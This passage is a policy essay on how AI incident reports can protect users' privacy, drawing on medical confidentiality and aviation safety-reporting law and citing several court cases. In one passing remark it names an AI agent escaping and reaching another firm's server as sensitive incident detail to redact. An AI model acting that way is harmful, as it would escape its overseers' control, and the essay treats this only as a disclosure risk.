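The public will get an annual summary of "anonymized and aggregated" information starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Neither law specifies whose identity the state should hide. If officials take "anonymized" to cover companies, a parent could learn that frontier developers had reported four incidents but not whether any involved the chatbot on her son's phone. Only a few companies train models of this size, so even a summary without names might identify some of them, and officials might respond by making it vaguer.

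SB 243, by contrast, keeps users' personal information out of the report and has the state publish the data. But the clause that bars personal information also limits the report to the listed items. The act requires operators to measure suicidal thinking among users by "evidence-based methods", yet an operator could not include the results in its report, even as a total. A ban on identifiers would have protected users just as well without keeping those results from the public.

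Companies have secrets worth protecting. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone arrange another escape. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident at a rival company to expose its confidential information through the mandatory report. They also say that fear of exposure leads to under-reporting, and suggest that Europe borrow from its aviation rules, which combine mandatory reports with protection for the people who file them.

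These are reasons to delay or redact parts of a report, and a regulator can examine them more easily if the company states which interest each redaction serves. The RAISE Act already requires this for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. New York did not extend that rule to incident reports. If it did, a company would have to cite security to black out the agent's route into another firm's server, and privacy to black out the man's last messages. It could not use either reason to withhold the date on which the crisis number stopped appearing.

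## How medicine combines patient confidentiality with mandatory reports

American hospitals must keep patient information confidential and also report deaths, infections and faulty equipment to outsiders. Federal and state law reconcile these duties through separate rules for separate purposes, some protecting patients and others protecting hospitals. The rules differ in who may see a patient's record, how much of it they may see, and what they may do with it afterwards.

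### The health privacy rule

The HIPAA privacy rule applies to hospitals, most doctors, health insurers and the contractors that handle their records, but not to an ordinary chatbot company. Twelve exceptions let those it covers disclose identifiable health information without the patient's permission. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists them all.

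If the man in the invented case had spent his seven months talking to a hospital psychiatrist instead of a chatbot, six of the exceptions might have applied to his file.

| Purpose | Who may receive the information | Main limit | What it could mean for the man's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying another law | Whoever that law names | Only what that law requires | The hospital could send any report that state law demands after a patient's suicide |
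| Public health | Authorities that track disease and injury, and companies whose products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates | An authority needs a legal mandate to collect it; a company may use it only for product safety and quality | A health department could study his death alongside other suicides |
| Oversight of health care | Agencies that license, inspect or audit | Usually not for investigating the patient | A licensing board could judge how the psychiatrist had treated him |
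| Legal proceedings | Courts and the parties to a case | A court order, or a subpoena with either notice to the patient or a request for a protective order | His family's lawyer could seek it, subject to the psychotherapy privilege |
| Law enforcement | Police and prosecutors | A warrant or another listed ground | Police could obtain it with a warrant |
| Averting a serious threat | Anyone able to prevent the harm, including its target | A good-faith belief that the threat is serious and imminent | The psychiatrist could have warned the business partner |

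All six exceptions allow disclosure but don't require it. The duty to report comes from another law, such as a state statute on gunshot wounds, and the privacy rule lets the hospital comply with that law.

The oversight exception is the most useful model for AI regulators. An agency may read patients' files to investigate a hospital, but it generally can't use this exception to investigate a patient, unless the inquiry concerns the patient's own care or a claim for health benefits. An agency that oversees a therapist may even read the separate notes the therapist wrote on counselling sessions, which have stronger protection than the rest of the file. A licensing board investigating the psychiatrist could therefore read the man's most private disclosures without his consent.

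Police face tighter limits. If they demand records without going through a judge, the request must be relevant and specific, and records without names must not be enough for the purpose. Officers who only want to identify or find a suspect can get a name, an address, a blood type and a few other details, but not DNA or dental records. A clinician may tell police that a patient has admitted taking part in a violent crime if the police need this to catch him, but not if he admitted it in therapy. So the psychiatrist could have warned someone that the man was about to commit an attack, but could not have used this exception to tell police that the man had confessed to a past one.

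Section 164.502 of the rule generally requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to disclose only the minimum necessary for the purpose, so a health department studying suicides would not normally receive an account of the man's debts. This limit does not apply when a doctor needs the file for treatment, when the patient asks for it or authorises its release, when the federal health department is enforcing the rule, or when another law requires the disclosure.

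In that last situation, the other law determines how much the hospital sends. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no limit on personal details in incident reports, and a "minimum necessary" rule copied from medicine would not fix this, because the reporting law's requirements would override it. Legislators would have to write the limit into the reporting law itself.

### A faulty pump, from the ward to the public database

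Medical device reports show how a regulator can learn about a product without learning who was using it. Suppose an infusion pump gives a 71-year-old woman ten times the intended dose of morphine after an operation, and she dies. Her chart records her name, the dose and the times. FDA rules require the hospital to report the death to the agency and the pump's manufacturer within ten working days.

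The form has fields for her age, sex and weight, a description of what happened, and a patient identifier. The FDA tells hospitals to enter initials or a code as the identifier instead of a name, so the report leaves the hospital without her name. The hospital can still match the code to her chart and answer later questions about her case.

The manufacturer investigates and normally has thirty days to send the FDA its own report, or five working days if the fault calls for urgent action to protect the public. The FDA then publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, after removing the patient's code, other details that would invade her privacy, trade secrets and the hospital's name. Anyone can read which pump failed and how, often with the patient's age and sex. The database cannot show how often such pumps fail, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported.

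Manufacturers sometimes need patients' names. The privacy rule lets hospitals give manufacturers identifiable information so that they can track products and notify patients during a recall. A company cannot warn a patient who has a defective pacemaker if it has only a code that it cannot trace to that patient.

Federal law also bars the use of the hospital's report as evidence in a private lawsuit, unless the hospital knew that the report contained something false. The woman's family can still rely on her chart, the pump and the testimony of witnesses. The restriction does not cover the manufacturer's own report, so the law protects the hospital that noticed the failure more than the company that made the pump.

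### When a therapist must warn

The privacy rule lets a clinician warn a potential victim, but state law determines whether the clinician must. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student at Berkeley, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

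The California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. In the case before the court, the psychologist had in effect already referred the patient to the police, but the victim was still killed.

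States have since set different rules. California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient makes a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's supreme court allowed a claim over foreseeable victims whom the patient had not named as targets.

The Texas Supreme Court rejected a duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999). A patient had told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather, and he later did. The court refused to hold the psychiatrist liable for failing to warn the family. State law allowed her to tell medical or law enforcement personnel, but not the family. A warning that California might expect from a therapist could therefore have breached confidentiality in Texas. The federal privacy rule does not resolve this difference, because its exception for serious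 threats applies only where a disclosure is consistent with other law.

A therapist in California who heard the hypothetical man's remarks about his business partner might not have had to warn anyone, because a wish is not clearly a serious threat. But the therapist could have asked him what he meant.

### Records that prosecutors cannot use against the patient

A stricter federal rule, 42 CFR Part 2, covers records of drug and alcohol treatment at federally supported programmes. Patients there may admit to crimes by explaining why they need help. Congress wanted them to be able to seek treatment without creating evidence for the police.

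The rule still allows auditors to see patients' files. If a government agency suspects that a clinic is billing for counselling sessions that never took place, its auditors can compare the bills with the files without asking the patients, as long as they protect the files and use them only for the audit. If one file mentions that a patient sold drugs, the auditors cannot give it to prosecutors for a case against him.

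A court can authorise investigators to use the files against the clinic, but they may not use what they learn against its patients. To prosecute a patient with his own treatment records, the authorities need his consent or a different court order. To issue that order, the judge must find, among other things, that the crime was extremely serious, such as a killing or an armed robbery, and that the need for the records outweighs the harm to the patient and to the clinic's ability to treat others. A 2024 revision, which programmes had to follow by February 2026, extended the restriction on using records against patients to civil and administrative proceedings.

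Part 2's strong protection makes it harder to warn people, because it has no general exception for threats to others. A counsellor who believes that a patient will hurt someone may have to get a court order or give the warning without revealing that the patient is in treatment.

### Privileged analysis and ordinary records

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 mainly protects hospitals. Congress passed it after the Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The Act's supporters expected staff to discuss mistakes more openly if nobody could use their words in a lawsuit.

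Under this voluntary scheme, a hospital prepares reports and analyses of errors and sends them to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them and recommends improvements. The material becomes "patient safety work product", which is confidential and privileged, so courts and agencies cannot demand it, with limited exceptions. Safety organisations may also contribute data to a national network of databases after a contractor removes identifying details.

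The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or anything else that a hospital collects or keeps separately from the scheme, even if the hospital sends the safety organisation a copy. Hospitals must still make the reports that other laws require. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, the patient's lawyer can still obtain the operating notes, and the state may require a report, but the staff's analysis of why nobody counted the sponges can be privileged.

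In practice, people disagree about where the original record ends and the analysis begins. The Florida Supreme Court's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (2017) concerned Marie Charles, who had suffered a severe neurological injury. Her brother sued the hospital for negligence and asked for its reports of adverse incidents, including those involving other patients. He relied on Amendment 7, which voters had added to Florida's constitution in 2004 to give patients access to such records.

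The hospital produced two internal reports about Marie Charles and the reports it had to file with the state. It withheld its other "occurrence reports" because it had placed them in its system for the patient safety organisation. An appeals court agreed that they were privileged. The Florida Supreme Court reversed that ruling because Florida law already required hospitals to create and keep reports of adverse incidents. It held that a hospital could not shield such documents by its "unilateral decision of where to place" them, and that the federal Act did not override Amendment 7.

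The hospital and the family had settled before the court heard argument, and two dissenting justices thought the court should not have ruled at all, according to WUSF's *Justices rule medical documents must be disclosed*. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2017 (Holland & Knight, 2017). The hospital was chiefly trying to protect its own record of mistakes. Patients' privacy was not the main obstacle to disclosure, because Amendment 7 forbids hospitals to reveal the identities of the patients involved.

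A later case, *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (2022), had the opposite result. The parents of a boy with cerebral palsy wanted a safety report that a hospital employee had written twelve days after his birth. Florida's First District Court of Appeal read the report privately and held that it was privileged. Unlike the documents in *Charles*, this report had gone to the hospital's safety organisation. State law also did not require the report, because the event did not meet the statutory definition of an adverse incident. The court asked Florida's supreme court to consider the issue.

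The two decisions make the definition of a reportable incident important, because the fewer events a hospital has to record under state law, the more of its internal reports can become privileged. If legislators gave AI companies the same privilege and kept SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, almost everything a company wrote about an ordinary user's death could be privileged.

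Uncertainty about the privilege has also weakened the scheme. The US health department's inspector general reports in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that some hospitals stay out, or share little, because they fear that courts won't uphold the privilege or that another part of the department will punish them. Only three safety organisations sent data to the national network in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one safety organisation said that it alone collected 500,000 a year.

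Patients' advocates, by contrast, told the inspector general they worried that hospitals might be sending reports into the scheme solely to keep them from families. The inspector general did not establish whether hospitals do this. Most of the five safety organisations that investigators interviewed did not accept reports from patients, partly because they were unsure whether the privilege would cover those reports.

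### How much harm hospitals notice

Hospitals cannot report harm they never identify. The inspector general has twice measured how much harm hospitals miss. Reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, and looked for cases in which care had caused harm. They then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had captured them.

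The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), examined patients discharged in October 2008. Hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured an estimated 14% of harmful events. Staff had not thought another 61% were reportable. The remaining 25% were kinds of events that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

The second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), examined patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harmful events among 770 patients, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. Hospital systems had missed 49% of these. For another 16%, it was unclear whether the hospital had captured the event, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals had definitely captured the remaining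 94 events, or about 35%. This is an improvement on 14%, but much less than the half that the study's title might suggest.

The reasons hospitals miss these events have changed less. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that hospital staff regarded 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects instead of harm. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying illness, and 16% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. Some hospitals expected reports only of serious injuries or deaths.

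Hospitals did not always report the events they captured to anyone outside. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), federal programme rules or state law required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported five. They told state authorities about only one of the eight events that state law covered. In one unreported case, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery and then died. These numbers are small, but an earlier study found the same pattern among 293 harmful events. State rules covered 35 of them, and hospitals had reported three to state systems.

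Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the 79 events that the rules did not cover. This count leaves out reports to patient safety organisations because the 2005 Act, to encourage reporting, protects even the fact that a hospital made one. This privilege makes it harder to measure how much reporting takes place.

AI companies could easily repeat the hospitals' mistakes. A company's staff might treat a chatbot's tendency to agree with a despairing user as a known limitation, just as hospital staff dismiss an injury as a known complication. They might also blame a death on the user's existing depression. An inspector could test such judgments by reading a sample of conversations, as the health inspectors read charts. If the conversations were sealed, nobody could check them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a provider that reported no incidents was safe or was failing to notice harm.

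### Which rules suit a chatbot company

Clinicians are licensed, know the patient and owe a duty of care. A chatbot provider may lack all three, and its own product may have caused the harm. These differences count most against copying *Tarasoff*, because the court judged therapists by what a competent colleague would have concluded, and providers have no comparable body of professional practice.

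When a patient talks about hurting someone, a therapist can also ask follow-up questions, see the patient again that week or arrange a hospital bed. An AI provider's reviewer usually has only the text. The provider may hold far more of a user's words than a therapist ever hears, but perhaps nobody has read them. A duty based on what the provider *should* have concluded would be hard for a court to apply fairly. The privacy rule's permission to warn would be easier to transfer to AI providers, since it requires only a good-faith belief that the danger is serious and imminent.

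An AI provider may be responsible for the harm it reports, but this is a less clear difference from medicine, because hospitals also cause harm and report on themselves. The inspector general found that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm from their care in October 2018. Hospitals' low reporting rates are therefore a reason for caution about letting AI companies decide which of their own failures qualify for reporting.

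Device reporting is closer to what an AI regulator needs, because it is about the product. When a pump fails and a patient dies, a nurse sees what happened and the hospital must itself tell the FDA, so the manufacturer cannot keep the death secret. But chatbots lack this safeguard, because no nurse is present when someone uses one at home. The provider is in the position of both the hospital and the manufacturer.

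Emergency doctors, therapists and coroners could supply some of the missing evidence, since they may learn that a chatbot was involved in an injury or a death. The privacy rule complicates this because its exception for product safety covers only products that the FDA regulates, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one. A doctor could still describe the case without identifying the patient, or send the details to a public health authority with a legal mandate to collect them. Legislators could give an agency that mandate for injuries involving AI.

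*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI because even well-designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. It suggests that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks this reporting uncovers without new AI-specific powers. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but the regulator would still need a lawful way to receive the evidence.

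Coded identities would also work well for AI incident reports. A provider could send excerpts under a code and keep the link between that code and the man's account, as the hospital does with the chart. This requires neither a licence nor a therapeutic relationship. Letting the provider decide how much is relevant would be the weak point. A hospital usually has little to gain by hiding a pump manufacturer's fault, but a provider could invoke "minimum necessary" to leave out the exchange that made its chatbot look worst. The regulator should therefore have the final say over which excerpts it needs.

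Part 2, the rule for addiction records, is also a good model because it protects information mainly by restricting how people use it, regardless of who first heard it. An AI law could let inspectors read conversations to investigate a provider but forbid prosecutors to use those copies against users. This would give users a reason to trust inspectors, although police could still try to get the same conversations from the provider with a warrant. Legislators would need to decide whether to include exceptions for extremely serious crimes, as Part 2 does, and for imminent threats, which Part 2 does not.

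The privilege for safety analysis is the riskiest of these rules to copy. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that keeping the monitoring of products already on the market fully confidential can create conflicts between commercial activity and public safety. A narrow version could still be useful, because engineers might write more frankly about why a safeguard failed if a plaintiff could not quote them. The man's conversation, the model version he used and the date the crisis number disappeared would have to remain ordinary records, even if the provider copied them into a privileged safety file.

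## How aviation protects reports and cockpit recordings

Aviation, like medicine, relies on people to report their own mistakes, but it goes further in protecting them from punishment. Its investigators also have cockpit recordings of what the pilots said to each other just before something went wrong, which is evidence that hospitals rarely have.

### A separate investigator

An American airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody was hurt. The NTSB investigates the cause, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines. Because the two roles are separate, investigators can criticise the regulator, and they have no power to suspend the licence of a pilot they interview. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes but cannot order them.

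Investigators need help from the engineers who built the aircraft, so the NTSB lets the manufacturer and the airline take part in finding the facts, but keeps out their lawyers and insurers. Federal law bars anyone from using the NTSB's own report in a lawsuit for damages. Injured passengers can still sue and use the investigators' factual reports, which leave out the NTSB's conclusions about the cause.

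Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN agency ICAO maintains, sets the international rules. It makes preventing accidents the only purpose of an investigation and leaves questions of blame to separate proceedings. European rules restrict the use of investigation records, but a competent national authority may release them if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to this and future investigations. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which proposes similar investigations for robots, describes the European restriction more strictly, saying that information from a major accident investigation may be used only for safety, and not to punish individuals or support legal claims against organisations.

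### One pilot's report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots.

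The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. It recognised that pilots would not trust a scheme run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. So it asked NASA to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976.

Suppose an airline captain misreads an instruction and descends 800 feet below her assigned altitude. Her co-pilot notices, they climb back, and the passengers never know. She then reports the mistake on NASA's form. She writes her name and contact details on a separate strip and describes what happened on the rest of the form.

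NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how analysts handle a report. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. One of them may phone the captain to ask how the controller phrased the instruction. If the controller has reported the same event, the analysts combine the two accounts. They return the strip to the captain, time-stamped as proof that she reported, and keep no copy. They also remove anything else that might identify her, including the airline's name and revealing details of the flight (NASA, 2021). Finally, they put the anonymous account in a public database and destroy the original.

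ASRS analysts categorise every report but choose only some for full analysis. If a report reveals a hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can remove it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marked a closed area, because pilots could miss it in bad weather. ASRS cannot require such changes.

The captain gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains. The FAA will not ask NASA for her report or use it against her. But the FAA may learn of the descent in some other way, perhaps from radar. In that case it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

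- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

Reports about accidents and crimes get neither protection. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. It advises people not to send such reports to ASRS. NASA bars its analysts from holding jobs with the FAA or an airline. In 2021 the FAA stated that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

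The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026, NASA said it was usually receiving more than 10,000 a month and had received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. These figures show that pilots trust the scheme, but not whether flying is becoming safer, because an increase could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that more of them are admitting to them.

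### Europe's compulsory reports

ASRS is voluntary, so the captain could have kept quiet. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) would probably have required her to report. Pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report listed kinds of occurrence to their employer or national authority within 72 hours, and an employer then has 72 hours to pass the report on. Anything not on the list can be reported through a voluntary channel. Accidents also go to a separate national investigator, whose work the regulation does not affect.

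Requiring people to report their own mistakes would be harsh without some protection. An airline may give the captain's personal details only to staff who absolutely need them, and the authority may not enter her name in its database. Her employer may not punish her for what she reported. The state generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach it learned of only from her report, though national criminal law still applies. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. Europeans call this approach "just culture".

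Under the regulation, a report can be both compulsory and protected. *AI for Safety Data Management*, a presentation by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), attributes part of the growth in reporting to the regulation. The number of reports doubled in eight years, but the agency's staff did not. An AI regulator that received reports about a product with a billion users would face the same strain on its staff from the start.

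### The recorder in the cockpit

An airliner's cockpit voice recorder is the closest thing in aviation to a conversation log. It records everything the pilots say, including gossip, complaints about management and worries about a marriage. Normally nobody listens to the recording. The recorder overwrites its oldest material, and in many aircraft the crew can erase the recording after landing safely.

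If the aircraft crashes, the NTSB takes the recorder. A small group, which can include people from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, listens to the recording and writes a transcript. American law forbids the NTSB to release the audio to the public, and the agency publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Annex 13 likewise keeps irrelevant parts out of the final report, and allows other uses of a recording only if a designated authority decides their benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations.

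A separate American statute bars a party to a lawsuit from obtaining the cockpit audio, or any unpublished part of the transcript, unless a judge has examined the material privately and concluded that the party cannot get a fair trial without it. The judge must then limit the material's use to that case and seal any audio that becomes evidence. The FAA's rules also forbid the agency from using a recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

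Publishing only the relevant parts of a recording protects pilots less when their conversation is part of what went wrong. In 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing fifty people. The pilots had been chatting during the approach, which broke the "sterile cockpit" rule against unnecessary talk at critical stages of a flight. The NTSB therefore published much of what they had said, including the first officer's remarks about her inexperience with ice.

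This would be the usual situation with a chatbot, because the conversation is the event under investigation. In the invented case, the man's most painful messages might be the most relevant.

Cockpit recorders can also lose evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off. The crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the recorder, which held only two hours of sound, so it recorded over everything they had said during the emergency. Congress voted later that year to require recorders that hold 25 hours. A similar choice would be harder to make for chatbots, because keeping chats longer exposes everyone who uses the service, not just a few people at work.

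### A court decides who may listen

In March 2015, an Air Canada flight from Toronto landed 740 feet short of the runway in Halifax, in wind and snow. Of the 133 passengers and five crew on board, 25 went to hospital. Some of the passengers sued the airline, its pilots, the airport and Airbus, the aircraft's manufacturer. Airbus wanted the cockpit recording for its defence. Canada's Transportation Safety Board held the only copy and had already published a report that assigned no blame. The Board refused to release the recording, and the airline and the pilots supported the refusal.

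Canadian law makes cockpit recordings privileged, but a judge or coroner can order disclosure if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada voted 7–2 to uphold a Nova Scotia judge's order to disclose a recording. The judge had listened to it in private and found it reliable, relevant and necessary to resolve the case. The two dissenters thought he had made legal errors and should have let the Board argue its case in private. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, only the parties and their lawyers, experts, consultants and insurers could have access to the recording.

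The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada read the statute as keeping cockpit recordings secret by default. Whoever wants a recording must show that it contains necessary evidence that they can't get elsewhere. A judge should not release it merely because it is more reliable than people's memories, and must weigh the need for it against the pilots' privacy and the effect on aviation safety.

A similar rule for conversation logs would protect them more than current law, which generally allows discovery of any relevant log, but less than Arizona's proposed privilege. The family in the invented case would probably obtain the log, since no witness heard the conversation and the provider may have the only copy. A judge would probably refuse a spouse looking for embarrassing material in a divorce. But users could not be sure in advance what a judge would release.

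Pilots can tolerate uncertainty about confidentiality better than chatbot users can, because pilots have to talk to each other to fly the aircraft, while chatbot users can withhold information.

| | Cockpit recording | Readable conversation log |
|---|---|---|
| Whose words | Professionals at work | Anyone, often at home |
| How far back it goes | Hours | Possibly years |
| Who can read or hear it before an incident | Normally nobody | The provider's staff |
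| Who controls it afterwards | An independent investigator | The provider |
| What the public may learn from the investigator | The relevant parts of a transcript | No investigator has this role |
| Use in a lawsuit | Restricted unless a judge finds it necessary | Generally available if relevant |

Most of the differences in the table favour the pilots, even though a chat log is usually more private than a cockpit recording. Unlike chatbot users, pilots also learn about the recorder in training and have unions, which have had decades to negotiate over its use.

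### The proposal to separate AI reports from liability

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis wants the EU's AI Act to follow aviation by separating incident reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. Ansari adds that airlines, regulators and investigators are separate institutions because, when one body plays several of these roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

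AI seems to need both reforms. Ezell and colleagues observe that companies do not know what liability they might incur by documenting an incident and sharing the details, which can discourage full reporting. They propose confidential channels, combined with some public release of data or regular reports on trends. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts the NTSB's detailed public record, which specialists compile through long investigations, with AI incident databases, which have no investigators of their own. One such database records that a helpline chatbot advised people with eating disorders to diet, but volunteers cannot make the company explain why this happened.

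The AI Act takes a different approach from aviation. The European Commission lists "ensure accountability" among the purposes of reporting under Article 73, alongside detecting risks early, and the authorities that receive the reports also enforce the Act. A Commission template for the most capable general-purpose models states that a report is no admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protection is much weaker than the captain's, because a report can still be damaging evidence and the template does not stop an authority from fining a company over what it has reported.

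An independent investigator seems the easier of the two reforms to defend, because it takes nothing away from victims. It could copy the relevant log soon after a death, as the NTSB takes the recorder after a crash, so that the provider no longer decided which excerpts outsiders saw. It could also publish a short account of what went wrong without publishing the conversation. It would depend on the provider's engineers to explain the system, as the NTSB depends on engineers at Boeing or Airbus. It would also need enough expertise to notice when the provider's engineers were wrong.

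*Robot Accident Investigation* points out that national bodies investigate only the most prominent accidents. Airlines and hospitals investigate hundreds or thousands of smaller events themselves each year, often within days or weeks. An AI investigator would likewise have to leave most incidents to providers and check a sample of their work.

### Reporting someone else's words

The captain who writes to NASA describes her own mistake, and she is the one protected. A provider that reports the man's death would be disclosing his words to explain a failure of its own product. A legal promise not to punish the provider would not protect the man's privacy.

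ASRS does protect other people in one respect, because its analysts also delete details that identify anyone named in a report. An AI scheme could do the same for users, but removing identifying details from a paragraph about an altitude is easier than removing them from an account of seven months of someone's life, where almost any detail may identify them.

It would be dangerous for an AI reporting scheme to copy the exception for crimes. Pilots lose little when NASA forwards reports of hijackings or drug running with names attached, because a report about a misread instruction seldom contains a confession. But people tell chatbots about drugs they have bought and their unpaid taxes. If an AI scheme sent every apparent crime to prosecutors, an incident report about a faulty safeguard could become a police referral about the user. The medical restriction on addiction records, which generally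 stops prosecutors from using a patient's file against him, suits these conversations better. So does the FAA's rule against using cockpit recordings to punish pilots.

### When nobody would have noticed

An airline can hardly hide a crash from the NTSB, because the deaths and wreckage are in public view. Smaller errors often leave traces too, since radar tracks the aircraft and a co-pilot or controller may have noticed. Many harms from AI have no such witnesses. For example, a man could die by suicide and nobody might know for months that he had been talking to a chatbot.

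This weakens the case for immunity, because a promise not to punish people gives them little reason to report if they don't expect to be caught. Suppose the captain thinks there is a 40% chance that the FAA will discover her descent and suspend her for 60 days. Filing a report takes her half an hour and spares her 24 days of suspension on average. Now suppose a provider notices that its chatbot has stopped showing a crisis number in long conversations, and thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone outside will find out. Immunity would make it safe to report the fault, but the provider already runs little risk by staying silent.

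A provider might still report out of conscience or to protect its reputation, and immunity would remove one reason not to. To give the provider a stronger reason to report, a regulator would have to make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, for example by inspecting samples of logs or taking reports from doctors, families and the provider's own employees.

### Immunity for pilots and immunity for companies

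Several reasons for protecting pilots apply poorly to companies. The captain may be the only person who knows why she misread the instruction. She gained nothing from the mistake and would have died with her passengers if it had caused a crash. Losing her licence could end her career, so she has a strong reason to keep quiet. And even if the FAA does not punish her, her airline is still responsible for training its crews and can still be sued.

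A company may also be the only one that knows what went wrong, which is the best argument for protecting its reports. But it chose the design, earned money from it, and could have spent more on testing. Its executives do not share the physical risk. If the law excused the company from all liability, the man's family might have nobody left to sue, and the company would have less reason to prevent further deaths.

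The pilot's closest counterpart is an engineer who discovers that a safeguard has failed. She may fear for her job, and she usually has little to gain from the failure. In American aviation, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) encourages employees like her at participating airlines and repair stations to voluntarily report possible precursors to accidents. The reports can also be useful to the company, but the scheme depends mainly on employees' willingness to speak.

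The FAA also offers companies leniency, but on stricter terms than it offers pilots. An airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a fine if the breach was inadvertent and the airline tells the FAA promptly, normally before the agency finds out. It must also stop the violation at once and make a lasting repair that the FAA accepts. An AI provider could similarly avoid a fine for a crisis number that disappeared if it reported the fault quickly, restored the number and showed that the repair worked in long conversations. The family could still sue, because the FAA's offer covers only the agency's own penalties.

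Aviation is a weak precedent for broader immunity for AI companies because its protections excuse little once someone has been hurt. The captain's waiver covers the descent that her co-pilot corrected. If the aircraft had hit the ground, her report would have gone to the NTSB and the FAA with her name on it, and her airline would have faced the passengers' families in court. A comparable AI scheme would protect a provider that reported a dangerous answer a user had ignored, but it would not excuse the provider from liability for the man's death.

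## Whether conversations can be anonymised and stay useful

Long chatbot conversations are harder to anonymise than pilots' reports. The largest attempt so far was in a copyright case, where a court ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of chats with the users' names removed.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers later joined. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles to users, and the best evidence was in the conversation logs. They were concerned that OpenAI was deleting this evidence, so on 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered the company to keep chats even after users deleted them (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but the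 company still holds some data from the previous five months, which only a small legal and security team can open.

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

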